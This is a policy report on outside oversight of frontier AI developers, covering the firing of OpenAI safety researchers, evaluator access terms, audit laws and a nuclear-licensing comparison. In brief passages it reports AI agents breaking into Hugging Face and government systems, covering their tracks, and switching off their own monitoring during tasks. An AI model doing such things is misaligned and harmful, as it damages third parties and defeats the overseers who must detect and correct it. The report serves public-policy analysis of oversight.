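The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, so from January they will choose the committee chairs. The members whose letters OpenAI could ignore will then belong to a majority that can issue subpoenas. Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee, which can investigate almost anything. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and a Democrat will decide whether his inquiry continues.

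After a subpoena, committees usually bargain with companies over trade secrets and security, which can take months. If a company refuses outright, the House can vote to hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to a president who wants to protect the industry. A federal law also lets the Senate ask a court to order a private company to comply.

Speed would still be a problem. The Boeing investigation took about 91 weeks from first demand to new law. At the seven-week pace that Epoch AI measured, the leading AI model would change 13 times in that period.

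AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats are discussing federal safety standards, independent evaluations and mandatory incident reports, with some Republican support. They have not agreed on whether federal rules should override state laws or whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI. Hassan has said she plans hearings. Most of the plans are for legislation, and no incoming chair seems to have promised to subpoena OpenAI's logs.

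## How have AI companies responded to being watched?

OpenAI answered Congress's letters late and withheld its logs, but in the same months it let outside investigators into its offices and reported some of its own accidents. Other developers have been nearly as inconsistent. One way to judge these responses is by whether information about a danger still reaches someone who can act on it. By that test, the companies have improved at reporting accidents, mostly since July 2026, but have a worse record with employees and critics who raise problems. The most disputed case is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers on October 1, 2026.

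### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use.

All three worried that companies might build models that do more of their reasoning internally. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it. A model that reasoned more internally might be more capable but would be harder to monitor. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, proposed that companies agree not to build such models, and Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal. Greenblatt was also the Redwood researcher on METR's investigation.

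The fullest account of these proposals and what followed is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report confused. Within weeks the company opened a leak inquiry. Security staff called in the three researchers and others and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete themselves. About a week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

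OpenAI told AFP that day that three people had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to The Standard. A week later the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being The Information's source and wrote that they had kept to the norms of the time. They asked OpenAI to host the outside evaluators Altman had promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

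OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 in a statement that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints in full. They wrote that the three researchers had violated clear policies and that the company had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but they gave no details of the breach. They also wrote that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

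| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| OpenAI fired the three after a leak inquiry that extended to their phones | Undisputed |
| Korbak and Balesni used Signal with disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt | Undisputed. Korbak calls this ordinary security practice; OpenAI says it had not approved Signal and had other reasons too |
| Wang opened a sensitive email meant for an executive | Undisputed. She says it was an accident that she reported within minutes; OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem |
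| The three mishandled sensitive information | Contested. OpenAI has published no evidence; the three say they never shared confidential information outside the company |
| OpenAI fired them because of their safety work | Contested. Korbak and Balesni believe it; OpenAI denies it |
| People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see | Unnamed sources, though Korbak and OpenAI each confirm part of it |
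| One or more of the three shared a memo meant for the board | Rumor. The three say OpenAI never raised it with them |

The researchers also disagree with OpenAI about what it told them. By their accounts, OpenAI told Korbak that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, told Balesni that he talked too much to outside safety groups, and told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. They say they got nothing in writing. Korbak answered that talking to METR was his job.

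### Was OpenAI protecting secrets or itself?

OpenAI has a reasonable case. A new model design could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and spying is a danger. The Free Press Journal reports that police arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms a few weeks before the firings. Anthropic, which has been more generous to METR, also tells its employees not to discuss model architectures with METR's staff. And if an employee's messages delete themselves, the company can't check whether the employee revealed a secret, which is a problem even if the employee did nothing wrong.

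OpenAI had also tolerated much public criticism from the same people. On September 10 Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slower development, so if the company wanted to remove people for speaking out, it had many others to choose from.

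Nobody outside OpenAI can check its case. By late October the company was referring to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but it still had not described one. Employment lawyers usually advise companies to say little about a dismissal, so silence isn't evidence that OpenAI is lying. But an engineer who has read both accounts knows that two colleagues who talked often to outside evaluators lost their jobs, and doesn't know what else they did, if anything. The safest course for that engineer is to avoid evaluators, whichever account is true. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules, without discussing the three cases.

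There is little direct evidence of such an effect. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties and raise concerns, but he has an obvious stake in the matter. Nobody seems to have surveyed OpenAI's staff.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, after METR hired Greenblatt. But OpenAI now controls evaluators' contact with employees more tightly, for example through its rule for Apollo about unapproved staff.

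The law gives an employee in Korbak's position little help. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to a manager with authority over them, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. It does not cover reports to a nonprofit evaluator, although an evaluator is more likely than a prosecutor to understand the problem.

In their October 29 letter, the House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was grounds for dismissal. They gave Altman until November 13 to answer. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a reply.

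The lawmakers' letter also cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. According to Constantin, the lawmakers complained that OpenAI's reply of August 31 had left this out. If the account is accurate, the employees told the right people, who could have acted but did not. An outside evaluator who heard the same warning in the spring could at least have asked about it again.

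### Contracts and subpoenas

Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks after an internal investigation. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said he was fired partly because he had earlier sent board members a memo criticizing the company's security. OpenAI denied that the memo was a reason for his firing.

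A month later, reports led OpenAI to drop its threat to departing employees' shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, had already given up his shares so that he could speak freely, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. The agreement Kokotajlo had refused would have barred him from saying this and from testifying in New York two years later.

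Google DeepMind has also restricted what its researchers publish. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had tightened its internal reviews and could delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. The reason seems to have been mainly commercial, because competitors had built products on its earlier publications, but the restrictions still keep information from outsiders.

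In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. A channel to an independent organization, with agreed rules about what staff could share, might have prevented the dispute over Korbak and Balesni.

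OpenAI's most criticized move against people outside the company was to subpoena nonprofits in 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, one of its founders. Musk was trying to stop OpenAI from becoming an ordinary for-profit company, and the nonprofits also opposed this. According to NBC News, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven of them, including the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

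Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that OpenAI was entitled to find out whether Musk was paying his supporters. Lawyers do ask such questions, and Musk had once been a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. Encode said it took no money from him. OpenAI's request for Encode's messages about a state safety bill is harder to explain, because the lawsuit was about corporate structure. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that this didn't seem great.

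The subpoenas did not silence the groups. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute has continued to grade the company. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, also on the list, sued OpenAI that September. But a subpoena can take weeks of a small nonprofit's time and leave it with a large legal bill. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that insurers then refused to cover the organization. Groups that decided not to criticize OpenAI because of these burdens would not appear in any count.

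### Lobbying over who gets the information

Companies can also work to change which outsiders have power over them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on most state AI laws. Parts of the industry supported the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Amodei had opposed it in the *New York Times*, and Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, so the leaked federal bill that Anthropic was promoting in late 2026 surprised many of the company's supporters.

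Anthropic's position changed less than this suggests. Amodei had also written in 2025 that a national transparency standard could replace the state laws, and there is a fair argument that companies can follow one good federal rule more easily than 50 different ones. But the draft would have barred states from requiring incident reports, which companies now send to a California agency under SB 53. Unless federal law required equally good reports, that agency would have stopped getting them. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the limits on states, and this part of the new text will probably affect outsiders more than the part about who may halt a model, because a government can't halt a model over a danger it doesn't know about.

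Others have opposed individual legislators. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It says it wants a single national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political committees. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards.

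Political spending is legal, and companies have a right to oppose laws they think are bad. The spending doesn't stop any particular information from getting out, but it makes legislators more reluctant to sponsor disclosure laws, and $100 million is far more than any of the nonprofits discussed earlier could spend on persuading them.

### Who disclosed the accidents first?

The companies' record is better on accidents, though they have often followed someone else's discovery.

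| Incident | Who made it known first | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI identified its own agents four days later |
| Anthropic's models enter three organizations' systems | Anthropic | July 30, for tests going back to April |
| An OpenAI model enters Australia's Medicare portal | OpenAI, to the government | 84 days after the breach |
| OpenAI breach in New South Wales | OpenAI, to the state | Within 48 hours |
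| A Google model enters three companies' systems | The *Wall Street Journal* | September; Google then confirmed it |
| Flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | METR and Redwood | 72 days after the visit ended |
| OpenAI's models switch off monitoring during two tasks | OpenAI | By late October |

The table can't show what share of accidents the companies disclose, because it leaves out undisclosed ones. But Hugging Face's decision to go public probably led to several of the later disclosures. Anthropic's announcement came ten days after OpenAI had traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of old training incidents that the attack had prompted.

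Some of this information has reached government bodies that can act on it. Australia's government is preparing a law. According to the *Washington Post*, the Federal Trade Commission, which can compel companies to produce documents, has opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI, though its scope is unclear.

Companies also choose what to emphasize. OpenAI announced on October 29 that it had replayed the Hugging Face attack against its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That is encouraging, but a monitor is more likely to catch an attack its designers have already studied. An earlier flag also helps only if somebody responds, and OpenAI had continued the tests after its security systems flagged suspicious activity.

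On the day of the dismissals, an outside security firm, Asymmetric Security, reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites, a detail that OpenAI's own account had not stressed.

### What may the assessors publish?

Inviting evaluators in is the most promising response, and the contracts determine how much the public learns. The terms have improved in some ways within a year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and approved which private details it could disclose. In METR and Redwood's monitoring review at OpenAI that summer, OpenAI received the full 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External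 evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

Apollo got better terms in November. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

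The rule on conversations is stricter. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo can't access the logs that would prove it, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions, so readers wouldn't learn what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, and staff may talk more freely if they know Apollo won't repeat their remarks in public. Apollo is still better off than a reporter with one unnamed source, since it can look for the evidence itself.

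The other assessors' terms differ. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. This is valuable because outsiders have seen less of training than of any other part of the work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks to Mowshowitz like a contractor's. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

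Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI set different terms for each assessor and decide much of what they examine. This is a fair description of the arrangement, although no law obliges OpenAI to admit anyone, and AI companies worry that evaluators could pass secrets to competitors. Korbak's criticism is narrower. According to NPR, he called Altman's promise of "employee-like access" an awkward overpromise that the company now wanted to walk back quietly.

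Anthropic's looser terms have already led to findings that legislators could use. In November METR published its review of how much Anthropic was using AI to build new models faster, and the findings alarmed many people in the field. Some responded by calling for new regulation, including Bores, the legislator whom Leading the Future had set out to defeat, and Calvin, whose messages OpenAI had subpoenaed.

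## Could AI developers be given watchers like those of a nuclear plant?

The evaluators working at Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies invited them, whereas federal law gives a nuclear intervenor rights that the utility can't take away. Lawmakers could give outsiders similar rights over AI developers, but most of an intervenor's rights exist only inside a licensing case, and most places don't require a license to train or release a model. The audit laws that Illinois and California passed in 2026 rely instead on auditors hired by the developer.

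### No license, no hearing

With no license to apply for, an AI developer decides for itself when to train a model and when to release it.

In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that would require large AI developers to register with the Commerce Department but not to obtain a license. A large developer could not train or run a frontier model without a disclosure statement on file. The statement would contain little more than the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the bill gives the department no power to refuse a complete one.

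Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have come closer to proposing a license, with a bill that would make the most powerful developers submit models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, also wants mandatory government review. Neither proposal has become law, and government testing would not by itself give outsiders a hearing.

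Developers need permits for the buildings that house their computers, and these permits often come with local hearings. In April 2025 residents of Memphis packed a hearing on an air permit for the gas turbines at xAI's data center. They talked mostly about pollution and their health, because the county health department could decide those matters. The department approved 15 turbines that July. Other local hearings cover a data center's water, land and demand for electricity. A town that can delay a data center has bargaining power, as the opponents of nuclear plants did, but the officials running the hearing have no authority over the safety of the models inside.

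### Five rights, one at a time

A would-be intervenor usually has 60 days to respond to a reactor application, but an AI developer can announce and release a model on the same day. The Illinois law requires a report on catastrophic risks "before or concurrently with" the release, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the FRONTIER Act has the same rule. The public would get no notice of a model used only in-house.

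A critic of an AI company can read the redacted safety framework and model reports it publishes. The FRONTIER Act would make a developer describe and justify each kind of redaction. The Commerce Department could review a redaction in an auditor's report that looked too broad, but only if federal officials or a participating state attorney general questioned it. A citizens' group could not ask for a review or use the Freedom of Information Act to get the auditor's full report from the department. The bill also gives outsiders no way to find out whether the department's own staff disagree with it, as government experts did over emergency cooling at nuclear plants.

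Living near a nuclear plant usually gives a person standing to intervene. AI models have no equivalent group of neighbors, and Hugging Face had no connection with OpenAI's test until the agents broke into its systems. A right to object to AI models would need another basis, perhaps one that let recognized safety groups act for the public.

Nobody currently has such a right. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and that both it and New York's RAISE Act expressly rule out private lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report safety incidents confidentially. The Commerce Department would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore reports from the public.

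The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was specific enough to resemble a contention in a nuclear licensing case. A licensing board would have had to rule on whether to admit it, and frontier AI lacks an equivalent requirement.

**Experts.** Nuclear intervenors may call expert witnesses, but they have to pay for them. AI critics have no hearing at which to call one. The nearest equivalent is an auditor whom the developer pays, and who doesn't work for the critics or have to answer their questions. To fund critics, a legislature could copy California's scheme for utility rate cases, in which the company pays the costs of a group that contributed to the decision. The FRONTIER Act would already charge large developers fees to fund its registry, so a second fee for outside experts would not be a big administrative step.

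An intervenor can sometimes delay a nuclear plant by raising an objection that the licensing board has to settle first. No outsider can delay an AI model, and under the FRONTIER Act only the commerce secretary could. The secretary would have to find that the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", roughly an approaching danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The secretary could then suspend training and internal use as well as release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable on a new finding.

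The burden of proof is therefore the reverse of that in a nuclear case. A utility has to prove its case on the disputed points before it can run the reactor, whereas an AI developer could run the model until the government had evidence that it was dangerous. Only the developer could ask for a hearing on the order, so a group that thought the secretary had lifted an order too early could not contest the decision.

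### Who hires the auditor?

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law applies mainly to developers of the most capable models with annual revenue above $500 million. Starting in 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it meets the law's requirements for safety frameworks. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. The public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

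California's two laws regulate auditors but don't require any company to hire one. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors can sell audits of compliance with state law. An auditor can't review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the company in the previous 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organization, for auditors who can show expertise in AI risk. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes a modest incentive to use one. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, the court can take the audit into account, though it doesn't settle the case.

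Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to begin registering auditors in 2027. He also asked for recommendations, due by November 16, on placing verification organizations inside frontier companies and on a kill switch that the government could verify.

The FRONTIER Act has two levels of audit. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Those that had spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. That organization would judge whether the framework itself was good enough, covering internal use as well as released models, and report at least every six months. If it concluded that a model posed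 an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The bill sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation lasts. A company with $5 billion in revenue over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so one continuing violation could cost it more than a fifth of its daily revenue. The fine would be a much smaller share of the largest developers' revenue, but it is still a far stronger threat than the single $1 million fine in California's disclosure law.

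The White House accord of September 29, 2026 also provides for internal and external auditors, but the companies can leave it at any time. President Trump called it "almost a constitution", according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026).

| Measure | Who picks and pays the auditor | What the public gets | Can anyone stop a release? | Status in December 2026 |
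|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Summary and redacted report | No such power reported; fines of up to $3 million | Law from January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Any company that chooses to have an audit | A register of auditors | No | Law; the state is still writing the rules |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer; the largest must choose a licensed organization | Summaries and redacted reports | The commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophe | In House committees |
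| White House accord | The company | No reported requirement | No | Signed; voluntary |

The bill is unlikely to pass in this Congress. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Neither seems to have happened by early December, when AP reported that lawmakers still had no consensus on what a federal law should contain. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

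If a later version passes, it could also remove some of the other measures in the table. The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive the federal reports and sue over violations, but they would depend on the federal system for information about problems.

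### Who would keep the auditors honest?

A September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, warned that auditors could become captured and that audit rules could act as "regulatory moats" protecting big companies from smaller competitors. Miranda Bogen, a former Meta employee who runs the group's AI lab, co-wrote the paper, which Broadband Breakfast described in *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She has also said that outside testers can't change companies' behavior unless regulators have other tools too.

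There is good reason to worry about capture. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a developer to make an auditor's payment depend on the audit's result, but the bill itself would not stop the developer from hiring a different auditor the next year. Suppose an auditor charges $4 million a year and would otherwise keep the client for five more years, earning another $20 million. If a harsh report makes the developer 30 percentage points more likely to switch, it costs the auditor an average of $6 million in future fees, which is more than the year's fee.

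The bill has a partial answer for its licensed organizations. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an organization's license if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives the organization a strong reason to report problems. But nobody could sue it after a catastrophe except for willful misconduct, so the threat of losing its license would have to be the main deterrent against lax assessments. Brundage and colleagues suggest further protections, including standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, other ways of paying auditors, and a nonprofit body to audit the auditors.

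All of this depends on an independent Commerce Department. The official who would license the organizations would be a political appointee of the commerce secretary, and the department's existing AI testing center is not an encouraging example. The center, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center.

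The report doesn't show that anyone has altered a finding. Some people told AP that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money, and it could use both. It has no permanent director and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets and about four days' revenue from one Diablo Canyon reactor in 1990. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, which makes it much harder for anyone to notice if political pressure changes a finding.

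Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted and regulated reactors. An administration that wants the United States to dominate AI and runs the center that tests American models has much the same conflict of interest. If one commerce secretary controls the auditors' licenses, the emergency orders and the government's own tests, all three may also fail together.

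### Secrets, speed and standards

Developers have practical objections to outside watchers with real rights. They fear that secrets will leak and that reviews will slow them down in a race, and they say nobody has agreed on what counts as safe.

Leaks are a real danger, because a foreign government would like to steal the weights of a leading model, the numbers that make it work. But companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers who test their security, as Brundage and colleagues point out. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. A few more people under such rules add little risk at a company that already has thousands of employees. A public hearing is harder to protect than an audit, but in nuclear licensing a party can see some security-sensitive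 documents if it needs them for its case and agrees to a protective order.

This reply works less well for the public. If only auditors can see the evidence, everyone else has to trust them, so it matters a lot who hires them.

*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, makes the complaint about speed best. It describes an imaginary country where only three firms can inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage of inspectors acts as a ban. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the leading AI model would change five or six times in nine months. The newsletter is right that few organizations can assess AI developers now. But the bill would not make a release wait for an assessment, and the duty to hire a licensed organization would begin a year after the department had licensed one with room for a client.

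A right to object before release would cause some delay. The typical leading model keeps its lead for about 49 days, so if the law required 30 days' notice from only one company, that company could lose more than half of its time in the lead. If all the leading companies had to wait, their releases would come in the same order a month later. Customers would also wait a month longer, and developers not covered by the law, such as those in China, would gain a month's advantage. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by working while the company trains the model, just as early hearings shorten delays in nuclear licensing.

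The lack of standards is the hardest of the three problems. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's laws partly because national and international AI standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss any serious mistake it made along the way.

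The FRONTIER Act's standard is vague. A model's safeguards would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects a model to save 10,000 lives through medical research, and there is a 1% chance that it will kill 500,000 people. The expected deaths are 5,000, so the model seems to pass, although no nuclear regulator would license a reactor with a 1% chance of killing that many people.

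But the AEC had only interim criteria for emergency cooling when intervenors began to object in 1971, and waiting for agreed standards would have delayed the hearings that improved those criteria. Until standards are agreed, auditors can also usefully check whether a company keeps its promises, as in Illinois, though a company can then pass more easily by promising less.

### Is a model enough like a reactor?

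Someone could accept all of these replies and still think nuclear power is the wrong comparison. A utility runs roughly the reactor that the NRC approved, while a developer can change a model every week. Developers can also repair software cheaply after release, so it often makes sense to ship a product and fix the problems users find.

These differences are a good argument against a year-long hearing for each model, but a weaker one against having any outside check before release. A company can repair a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published a model's weights for anyone to download, neither the company nor an emergency order can take them back. Repair after release also doesn't help with harm that begins during internal use, as it did in July 2026.

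The comparison with nuclear plants fits AI companies better than their models. Frontier developers, like nuclear utilities, are few, well funded and hard for outsiders to understand, and their accidents can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Their safety rules and lines of authority also change more slowly than their models.

That suggests a smaller version of the intervenor's right, aimed at a company's safety framework. Illinois already requires developers to review their frameworks every year and to publish any major change, with a justification, within 30 days. A legislature could require developers to publish changes before they took effect, and let outsiders file specific, supported objections that the company had to answer in writing. Model releases would not have to wait for this process. Critics could have used it when four leading developers weakened their pledges to stop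 dangerous work. It would still need a regulator with the power to reject inadequate answers, and neither Illinois nor California has created one.
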